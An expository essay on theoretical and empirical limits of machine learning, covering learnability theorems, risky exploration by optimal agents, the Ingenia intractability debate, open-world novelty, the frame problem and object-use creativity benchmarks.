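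All of these successes are only eventual, because the average loss has no deadline for approaching zero. A learner could make mistakes for a thousand years and still meet the definition. Hanneke also proves that no statistical test can reliably establish from data whether a process allows this kind of learning, so we have to assume that it does.

The guarantee also requires a cap on the loss from a mistake. If losses can be arbitrarily large, learning every possible function is feasible only when the process visits a finite number of different cases. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that a learner that memorises answers is then as good as any by this standard, so the guarantee holds only where memorised answers are enough.

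### When exploration is fatal

A learner that only predicts can recover from a mistake on the next case, but one that acts can make a mistake that leaves it no next case. The guarantee for the service-station program was empty in environments where this can happen. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a stronger kind of guarantee is itself dangerous.

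An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually acts as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that such agents are possible in theory, at least for agents that look only a limited distance ahead. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Their argument then goes as follows:

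1. Suppose the agent has tried something a few times, such as jumping off a roof, and never does it again despite having endless opportunities.
2. There is another computable environment that looks exactly the same so far but would give perfect rewards forever after one more jump.
3. An agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to jump again. The same reasoning applies after every later jump.
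4. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeated attempts will eventually do so.

With a 1% risk per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, and a real-world agent would lose many other abilities along with that one. The definition of optimality offers little protection, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

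People face the same choice. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and so gave up any guarantee of finding out. An agent that weighs risks by Bayes's rule may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. One is safe and always earns half a point. The other earns nothing at first but may start earning a full point at some unknown time. If the second action still earns nothing at step 100, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it never will, and another try is no longer worth giving up the safe half point. If the second action starts earning points at step 200, the agent will not discover this. Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable when exploration could be fatal.

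They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and needs help less and less often. As in the cultural learning Henrich describes, the learner benefits from trials it did not have to survive. This approach works only if the mentor can be trusted to explore safely, and there may be no such mentor in a situation new to everyone.

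### Whom the proofs bind

The theorems differ in how widely they apply.

| Result | What it rules out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Doing well in every possible world without a fitting bias | Any agent |
| Legg's defeating sequence | A program that learns every computable sequence | Any algorithm |
| Legg's complexity theorem | A simple program that learns every sequence up to a high complexity | Any algorithm |
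| Incomputability of Solomonoff induction | A program that makes the ideal predictions | Any algorithm |
| Conditions of Hanneke and Blanchard | Learning arbitrary answers while new kinds of case stay common | Any agent |
| Hanneke's result on frozen learners | One frozen method that succeeds wherever some method could | One recipe |
| Theorem of Cohen and colleagues | A guarantee of eventual optimality everywhere without courting destruction | Any agent |

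All of these results apply to hand-written rules as well as to learning from data. Legg's construction, for example, works on any program that makes predictions, whoever wrote it. An engineer's knowledge is also a bias, and it may fit the next situation no better than a learned bias would.

A limit on all algorithms can still leave them able to solve many problems. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, apply similar reasoning to mathematics. No algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, so they expect open questions to remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. But people still prove new theorems, and this argument doesn't rule out a program doing the same.

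The no-free-lunch theorem applies less obviously to people. Wolpert applies it to scientists, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald exempt any way of reasoning that can't be reduced to a formal rule, which they think may include everyday human thought. Even with this exemption, if the four answers in the oatmeal example are equally likely whatever the taster knows, an informal hunch will be wrong as often as a formal prediction.

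Legg's results apply to people only if an algorithm could in principle reproduce human thought. Some theorists deny that one could because they believe organisms are not computable. If they are right, people might learn sequences that no program can learn, although nobody has shown this. People would still need a bias that fits their world, and they still could not safely test whether a potentially fatal action, such as jumping off a roof, leads to a good outcome.

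## Is learning human-like behaviour from examples computationally infeasible?

A learner may have all the data it needs and still fail because, like one of Legg's predictors, it would take too long to calculate the answer. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial in its size n, such as n² or n³. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps per second. A method that takes n³ steps solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a second for size 30, 13 days for size 50 and 40 trillion years for size 100. With the second method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time, so faster hardware does little to overcome this kind of limit.

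Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour is intractable. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves as people do could exist, but they argue that nobody could find it by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, the limit applies to every method of learning from data, including those not yet invented.

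### The problem of AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, only some, B_s, are human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

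Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat this chance level. The engineer only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

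This is a very weak requirement. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. If δ is also 1/n², the engineer needs to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier in other ways. The examples are free, unbiased and without errors, the engineer can use any learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. They reason that real engineers work under worse conditions, so if this problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

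### The Ingenia theorem

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example consists of n bits and a label, which is 0 or 1. One of two things is true of the source of the examples:

- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits predicts the label correctly every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to find out which. This can be hard even though the two possibilities are so far apart, because a perfect rule can be so well hidden that the labels look random to anyone who hasn't found it. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many scheduling and routing problems. Researchers have looked for such methods for decades without finding any. Most experts believe that none exists,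 but nobody has proved it.

The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable as well. The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the n bits as the situation and the label as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
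4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If it clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If the labels are unpredictable, no program of the permitted length can beat chance, so the test will almost certainly give the right answer. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a small probability of finding a program that beats chance, so running M enough times makes a success very likely. For example, if one run in 10,000 succeeds on average, the probability that 50,000 runs all fail is less than 1%. The whole procedure is fast, so by Hirahara's result M cannot exist unless the experts are wrong about NP-hard problems.

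Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that machine learning will not produce human-level AI within the next few decades. They argue that engineers built every existing system in a feasible amount of time, so none can have solved an intractable problem. They call these systems "at best decoys", which behave unlike people in an enormous number of situations. The same argument applies, in their view, to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because people can use each in an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, since a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

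As evidence, they cite studies in which AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more strictly. The theorem would explain this pattern, but so would a shortage of suitable training data.

### Two meanings of one symbol

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) replied that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In the proof, D is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the strange ones that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. A method could learn well from human examples but fail on those strange distributions. The second step of the proof would then not hold, so there would be no contradiction.

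An appendix to the original paper does require the method to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can succeed under that definition, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1980s that some such rules are too hard to learn, under the usual assumptions. That result doesn't show whether human behaviour follows one of these hard-to-learn rules.

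Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would prove false claims. The mathematics does not refer to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the photograph collection that Dohare and colleagues used, and conclude that no program can feasibly learn to classify its images. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The argument would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

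Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes far too little. A computer can easily generate sentences that no person would say and chess games that break the rules, whereas human behaviour has much structure that a learner could exploit. Van Rooij has repeated the original conclusion in later work. In another paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy maintains that the proof establishes only that some unlearnable functions exist. He finds that many other arguments against language models are also claims about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data, and that the claims precise enough to state mathematically are far from proved.

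### What a repaired proof would need

To repair the proof, someone would first have to define "human-like" behaviour mathematically. Nobody has done this, and without such a definition, one can't prove that human behaviour contains a hard problem.

A critic might try to avoid this by finding one part of human behaviour that is clearly unlearnable, though it would also have to be important. People can encrypt a message with pen and paper, for example, and a good cipher is designed to prevent anyone from learning its rule from its output. But Guerzhoy points out that the difficulty of learning to encrypt depends largely on what the examples include. If they leave out the secret key, no person or machine can learn to predict the encrypted text, so the failure would hardly show that a machine is less capable than a human. If they include the intermediate steps, or if the training data contain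 a program for the same cipher, the task may be easy. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads.

The repair would also have to account for the learner's inductive bias, since the no-free-lunch theorems allow a learner to succeed when its bias suits the problem. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited photographs. A learner with the right bias could succeed even if a blind search for a human-like program were hopeless. Guerzhoy acknowledges that people may never find a suitable bias for human-level AI, but this does not prove that none exists.

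### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable because of its worst cases. For example, deciding whether any guest list for a party satisfies a long set of conditions such as "Ann or Bob comes, or Carol stays away" is NP-hard in general. But if each condition mentions at most two people, a computer can do it quickly even with thousands of guests. Guerzhoy uses the mathematical version of this example to explain a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' argument. They have shown that learning is hard for some distributions, but they would need to show that human behaviour is one of them.

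Neural networks are another example. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, to decide whether a network of just three simple units can classify a given set of examples perfectly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this does not make every practical training problem hard. Engineers regularly train networks with billions of parameters. They can accept some errors and use a far larger network than the task requires.

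The limit on size matters in the Ingenia theorem too. In the "chance" case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a program longer than k bits might still predict the labels, so the proof does not cover a learner that may exceed the limit. Van Rooij and colleagues say that an engineer who buys more memory faces the problem again with a larger K. But for any one source of examples, a larger K can only make the task easier, because every program that fit within the old limit also fits within the new one.

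Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems are decoys is especially hard to defend, because they hold that these systems fail even the theorem's very low standard. Suppose the situation is a written question and the behaviour is a reply of a few dozen letters. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, whereas a current language model usually gives a reply that a person could have written. Strict tests may reveal many differences between the model and people, but the model would still perform better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that these situations are simple and that the success will disappear as situations become more complex. The theorem can't be used to predict when that would happen, since it describes how difficulty grows and gives no figure for any particular size.

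Nobody has proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, however, and Guerzhoy does not claim to. The best general result is in Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, which constructs a practical counterpart to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. This predictor can predict a sequence produced by any unknown process, including a partly random one, in time polynomial in the process's own running time. If human thinking is a reasonably fast computation, this would cover human behaviour. But the method works only if computers can efficiently calculate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which case they could also break standard encryption. Most experts expect that they can't. Hopes of learning human behaviour therefore rest on its particular structure, for which the evidence is experimental.

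### Evolution and childhood

Humans exist, so some physical process produced human-level behaviour. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks no physical process can feasibly do this must accept that either experts are wrong to conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, or human evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident is logically possible, because only a planet where it happened would have anyone to wonder about it, but Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the conjecture.

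Van Rooij and colleagues can escape this dilemma, because evolution did not have to solve AI-by-Learning. It had no examples of human behaviour to match, which made its task easier, since whatever behaviour emerged became human behaviour by definition. But engineers do not have to match human behaviour either. A driverless car that avoids a crash in a way no human driver would think of has still coped with the situation. If the theorem concerns only the imitation of people, it leaves open whether machines could reach general intelligence by another route.

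Childhood is a closer parallel. Children see what other people do in various situations and learn to behave acceptably in both those situations and new ones. If human thinking is computation, their brains are running a learning method, and van Rooij and colleagues intend their theorem to cover every such method. So if the theorem applied to the actual distribution of human behaviour, it would seem to imply that children could not feasibly learn to behave this way.

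The obvious reply is that children inherit expectations about objects and people, can ask questions and receive correction, and have the same kind of brain as the people they are learning from. The similar brain may help a great deal, since a child can often guess what someone wants by considering what they would want themselves. Together, these advantages give children an inductive bias that fits human behaviour unusually well. But this would mean Guerzhoy is right that the difficulty depends on the learner's bias, and a machine could in principle receive a similar bias from its designers or from earlier training.

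Childhood also provides some evidence about the distribution itself, because languages, manners and crafts survive only if each generation can learn them. This part of human behaviour must therefore be learnable in a feasible time by at least one kind of learner. The argument does not apply to what children inherit, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce. Nobody knows how much of that inheritance a machine would need, or whether examples of human behaviour contain enough information to recover it.

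## Does an open world produce situations that no training or algorithm can prepare for?

Critics of AI often conflate two arguments that start from the fact that an open world will contain situations nobody has imagined. The first is that current training methods prepare a system only for what its makers can foresee, in which case engineers need better methods. The second is that no computer program can respond to something truly new, however people write or train it, because living things do something that computation cannot. The first argument does not imply the second. Lehman and colleagues, for example, make the first in detail but say they do not doubt that an algorithm could be intelligent.

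### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the Rs are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step takes a second. A loss 17 minutes away then counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so the agent would accept a loss of 10,000 points at that time to gain a single point now. Engineers can bring γ closer to 1, but this tends to slow learning down.

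Lehman and colleagues argue that many of the usual assumptions in training together describe a world without real surprises. Training usually assumes that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in. It also divides experience into separate episodes that each start afresh, so a robot can wear out its motors to finish a task slightly faster and begin the next episode with them restored. Most methods also use only the average reward. By that measure, two taxis that each take 40 minutes on average are equally good, even if one varies by 5 minutes and the other by 20, which matters to a passenger with a train to catch.

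A designer can include the missed train in the reward only if they think of it first. Researchers have developed methods that allow for worst cases, noise or changing conditions, but Lehman and colleagues object that someone still has to specify what might change and by how much.

Training a single agent also hides the risk that many copies of it will fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day and staff can deal with it. If a single rare condition causes all of them, the average is the same, but nothing goes wrong for years and then all 1,000 cars fail at once. Lehman and colleagues described this danger for driverless cars in January 2025, eleven months before the San Francisco power cut.

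They also warn that optimising under false assumptions can make matters worse. Before the financial crisis of 2007, lenders assumed that many borrowers would not default at once. The more closely lenders fitted their business to that assumption, the more they stood to lose when it proved false.

### Anticipating surprises or filtering for survivors

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect varied problems, add others they imagine might arise, train one system until it handles them well, and release it into a world that keeps changing. The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", is to keep producing many different solutions, expose them to whatever happens, and discard those that fail, so nobody has to predict the next surprise. Evolution, markets and science largely work this way.

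Lehman and colleagues' main example is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes of North America from Europe in the late 1980s in the ballast tanks of ships. It spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. They contrast it with driving software. They found it hard to imagine that a system trained only on American roads could drive in Britain without further training, although human drivers do this regularly. Wayve has since taken its system from Britain to America, but the system needed local data to drive well, so the move does not show whether software can make such a switch without further training.

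They attribute evolution's success to several conditions that work together. Lineages survive only if they cope with whatever happens over very long periods. Variation keeps producing new ways to live, which create new situations for other species. Evolution can also change anything about an organism, including how it learns. Some of the results are crude but widely useful. For example, toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces, so neither has to recognise a particular predator.

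The zebra mussel is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Great Lakes had fresh water and plenty of food, and the mussel's old way of life worked there. If novelty means a change that makes a sound strategy fail, the lakes were hardly novel to it. We also hear much less about species that travelled in ballast tanks and died on arrival. Filtering can preserve life as a whole while eliminating most individuals and species. Trilobites, for instance, lasted more than 200 million years before better-adapted fish helped drive them into decline.

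A taxi company cannot let its worst software crash in order to find the best. It could do the filtering in simulation, but then someone has to imagine the tests again. For language models, Lehman and colleagues suggest a partial way around this problem, training competing models on text in the order people wrote it. Each new year of text would test what the models had learned from earlier years, and it would contain real surprises because earlier writers did not know what was coming. This is only a proposal, and Lehman and colleagues knew of no work that had directly tackled unforeseen situations through open-ended search.

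### Can we put odds on the unforeseen?

Friedman's reply to Knight also applies to the argument made by Lehman and colleagues. If people act as if they had assigned a probability to every conceivable event, unforeseen events need no separate theory. A driver who slows down near a strange vehicle acts as if there were some chance that the vehicle would do something dangerous. A statistician who follows Bayes's rule can also reserve some probability for "something I have not thought of".

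Past surprises can even help to estimate this probability. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing:

probability that the next case is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

Here N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet of cars records 10,000 odd events, and 200 of them are the only one of their kind, the next odd event has about a 2% chance of being something new. The estimate doesn't require knowing what the new event will be, but it does assume that events keep coming from the same source, so it can be badly wrong if the world starts to change faster.

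Devereaux and Koppl hold that Bayesian models can represent only risk, because they begin with a complete set of possible states of the world. The model assigns no probability at all to an event outside that set. Adding a state called "something else" doesn't fully solve this, because Bayes's rule requires the probability of each observation in every state. If the strange vehicle starts to roll sideways, nobody can say whether "something else" has become twice or two thousand times as likely.

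For some decisions, it makes little difference who is right. Lehman and colleagues point out that an aircraft with just enough fuel for its journey is slightly cheaper to fly on a normal day but has no margin for an unexpected one. A Bayesian can justify the extra fuel by giving some probability to unknown causes of delay. But to work out what to do when a surprise arrives, the agent has to come up with a new hypothesis, as the learner in the lamp example would have had to think of the fan. Friedman's reply may justify keeping the language of probability, but it does not explain how training could produce this ability.

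### Does learning to learn prepare a system?

Meta-learning is meant to prepare a system for new tasks by training it on many others. Lehman and colleagues argue that the designer still has to anticipate a range of tasks, instead of a range of cases. The training rewards the system for recognising familiar kinds of task, not for being able to learn tasks outside that range.

Their full argument has three premises. An open world keeps producing unanticipated situations, standard training rewards success only in anticipated ones, and evolution produces robust creatures without relying on anticipation. They conclude that machine learning should change its methods if the goal is general intelligence. The premises support the search for other methods, but they do not prove that the present ones must fail, because training can produce abilities that it does not reward, just as humans can fly airliners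 although evolution did not select for that ability. For example, the transformers trained on a narrow range of weighted sums did better outside that range than an ideal learner that assumed every sum fell within it.

Lehman and colleagues could answer that evolution tested our ancestors in far more varied ways than any laboratory tests its programs. That seems true, but it is a difference of degree, and experiments have to show how far the unrewarded abilities reach. Their paper cited the first ARC test as a sign of the weakness they had in mind, because language models had failed it until shortly before. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 is more than their argument would lead one to expect, even allowing for its developers' familiarity with that type of game.

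Samothrakis and colleagues propose a harder test using what they call games of Knightian uncertainty, where the rules, rewards and possible moves can all change abruptly at any point. They suggest training a program on chess, testing it on variants with shuffled pieces or other boards, and then giving it poker or backgammon with only five to ten demonstration games. Current language models have been trained on text about poker and backgammon, so the test would now need games that nobody has written about.

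The legal scholar Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, offers a similar example. He imagines that Ke Jie, a leading Go player, changes the rules so that players can capture stones only at the edges of the board. Ke Jie would then easily beat the Go program AlphaGo until it had retrained. The example illustrates a weakness of systems that stop learning, but it also favors Ke Jie, because he knows the new rule and the program does not. Fagan draws on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's view that learning requires a pattern the learner can detect and a context that stays similar enough for the pattern to recur. Human inventions keep breaking the second condition. Fagan concludes that perfect prediction is impossible, but people can't predict perfectly either, he notes, so the limit applies to any agent.

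### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the trouble lay in the idea of following rules, so better training would not be enough to fix it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he considers someone betting on a horse race. Usually the bettor need only look at the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and sometimes such a fact decides the race. A person who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it could matter, but nobody could have given a program a complete list of such facts.

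AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower problem. A program that reasons by logic must be given statements of both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, for instance that painting a wall does not move it. With 100 facts and 20 actions, that could take up to 2,000 statements. Logicians later found compact ways to express this. Philosophers kept the name for the broader problem of how to tell what is relevant without checking everything.

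Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem with a thought experiment in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant effects, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the effects to ignore.

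Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any fact can matter in some situation.
2. A program must either check every fact it has or follow rules about which facts to ignore.
3. Checking everything takes too long. If facts can matter in combination, 1,000 facts already give 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.
4. A rule about what to ignore is right only in some contexts. The program needs further rules to recognise the context, and others to apply those, without end.
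5. People usually notice what matters without any of this.

He concludes that people do not find what is relevant by following rules, and that a program which depends on rules cannot match them.

The argument was strong against the programs of its time, but its second premise does not fit a trained network. A language model processes all the parts of its input together, and its parameters determine how strongly each part affects the output. It has no list of facts to search and no written rules about relevance. The computer still follows rules when it multiplies and adds, but these rules are not about horses or jockeys. The endless series of rules in the fourth premise therefore never begins.

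Dreyfus partly recognised this in the introduction to a 1992 edition of the book, where he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their needs, desires and bodily experience. This is a weaker claim, since a network might judge relevance well in many situations without agreeing with people in all of them. Networks still misjudge what matters, as GPT-5.5 did when it mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout. For trained systems, the frame problem now looks like a source of errors that may become rarer rather than proof that they must fail.

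### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a more recent argument that is meant to cover trained networks as well. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a creature with goals. A screwdriver can tighten screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can drive a car, hold papers down, serve as the frame of a tractor or crack coconuts on one of its corners.

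The argument has these steps:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on goals and circumstances that keep changing.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. An engine block holds papers down because it is heavy, but it cracks coconuts because it has hard corners.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from the objects, properties and relations that its designers have defined, explicitly or through the training set-up.
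4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a use that was not already implicit in those definitions.
5. Organisms do discover such uses.

Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any computer program, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms. They compare a program to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways, all determined by the shape of the bricks. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, the parts can have any shape and the old rules of assembly no longer apply. In their view, living creatures can go beyond a fixed set of possibilities in the same way.

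### From "cannot list" to "cannot generate"

The conclusion depends on moving from the claim that nobody can list all the uses to the different claim that no algorithm can generate them. Nobody can finish a list of the whole numbers, but a program that keeps adding one will eventually reach any number you name.

A program can also handle things that have no natural order, such as the pieces someone might cut from a plastic cube. This matters because Roli and colleagues could object that whole numbers follow a rule and uses do not. A cube with sides of ten centimetres contains a million cells of one cubic millimetre. Each cell is either part of the piece or not, so a million bits can describe any piece at that level of detail. There are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, far too many to list, but a computer can store any one of them, change it and calculate whether the piece would hold a door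 open. The Lego example shows that a vocabulary of whole bricks is too limited, and a finer vocabulary removes much of the difficulty.

The same is true of uses. If a person can describe a use in a sentence, a program that prints all possible strings of letters will eventually print that sentence. For some collections, such as all programs that never stop, no program can list every member and nothing else. But a program can still list as many members of that collection as you like, because programs that loop forever are easy to write. So even if the uses of a screwdriver formed such a collection, this would not put any particular use out of reach.

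A program that prints random strings would take far too long to find a use that works, and it could not distinguish that use from the other strings. A better version of the argument would be that no algorithm can find and recognise a good use in a reasonable time.

Roli and colleagues come close to this when they discuss a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that these properties matter and that the block's movement to the left does not. If success takes several such discoveries, and none of them brings a visible improvement, the robot can succeed only by luck, unless its makers gave it the necessary concepts. In that case, Roli and colleagues argue, it has not discovered anything new.

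This describes a real difficulty, since search is slow when partial progress brings no reward. But the difficulty is the familiar one of too many possibilities and too little knowledge, and training can provide knowledge. A robot that has learned about hardness, corners and force from other tasks could combine that knowledge when it encounters a coconut. It can also learn from the attempt. Its program and inputs determine what it does, but the inputs come from the world, and a cracked coconut gives it information that its designers never put in.

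If Roli and colleagues reply that the use was already implicit in what the robot had learned, they should say the same of people, since someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block also relies on earlier knowledge of hard things and corners. Either both have discovered a new use or neither has. And if every success by a program counts as proof that the use was already implicit, no experiment could count against the argument.

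### Does a system need goals of its own?

Roli and colleagues give another reason to treat organisms differently from algorithms. An organism continually makes and repairs itself, so things can be good or bad for it. They argue that this gives it goals, which make some features of the world relevant to it, and that an algorithm has no goals because nothing matters to it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists self-manufacture as the first of three basic differences between living systems and algorithms.

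Even if this is right, it mainly concerns who chooses the goal. A robot asked to open a coconut has a standard for success, and it can look for a hard corner without being hungry. A robot without needs might never decide to open a coconut unprompted, which could matter in an emergency where nobody has given it a goal. But it could still find a new way to reach a goal it was given.

Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's actions do not come from the history of its own internal organisation. In an online discussion of the paper, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter objects that a language model's parameters and input are exactly such a history. The objection is fair if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean the history of a body that has kept itself alive. They would still need to show why finding a use for a screwdriver requires that kind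 of history.

They consider the possibility that no experiment could distinguish a real agent from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that organisms can also maintain and repair themselves, and that their own account explains more about living things. Both points may be true, but a system that perfectly imitated an inventive agent would cope with new situations as well as the agent does. They also accept that one can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it left out, although the process never ends. This means that no model is ever complete, which is a limit for people too.

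### Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith base their argument on the brain rather than on the uses of objects. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run the model on a computer. Their conclusion that machines can't match human intelligence also requires a third premise, that a machine could match it only by using such a model.

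Landgrebe and Smith support the second premise by pointing to features of complex systems. Living things constantly take in energy and never reach equilibrium, their parts affect each other differently in different contexts, and small causes can have large effects. Such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that even a long record of their past behaviour may not represent their future behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning, arguing that if past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones, a program trained on them has no sound basis for continuing a new one.

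The second premise is plausible if the model has to predict everything a brain will do, but a model can be useful without doing that. Forecasts of tomorrow's weather are useful even though nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year. The third premise is the weakest, because a program that handles a new situation doesn't have to reproduce how a person would handle it, just as aircraft fly without a model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that no other route to general intelligence exists, but the complexity of the brain doesn't establish that.

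Conversation is now a poor example for those who argue that learned systems can't handle open-ended situations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then decide which was which. The judges picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human-like persona, as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and passing as human doesn't show that the program understood the other person. But every conversation was new, and a system trained on past conversations responded well enough that judges usually took it for the human. We have to test a system on a particular task to find out whether the past is representative enough.

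### Inventing uses for objects

Experiments can address Roli and colleagues' claim that algorithms cannot improvise with objects. Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses of everyday things. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this task to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. On average, the chatbots' ideas scored higher than the people's, partly because many people gave some weak or ordinary answers. The best human ideas matched or beat those of the chatbots.

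That result is evidence against the idea that programs can only repeat an object's standard use, but it is much weaker evidence that they can discover new uses. The test is well known, so the chatbots' training data probably included many published answers, and an idea can sound original without being new. The test also didn't require anyone to make the ideas work.

Problems with a definite goal are more demanding. *MacGyver* (2023) is a collection of 1,683 written problems that call for unconventional uses of objects, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *CreativityBench*. They used language models to help describe more than 4,000 household objects, their parts, the properties of each part and what those properties make possible. They then generated 14,000 tasks from over 150,000 such descriptions. In one of their illustrations,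 a person can open a sealed box with a key because the key has a hard, narrow tip.

In one test, ten language models often chose a suitable object but failed to identify the part that would do the job or explain why it would work. Performance fell by more than 60% when the models had to get these details right. The gains from model size soon levelled off, and all the models did worse when the object's use was rare. Skill at logical reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, was better at finding unusual tools than models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

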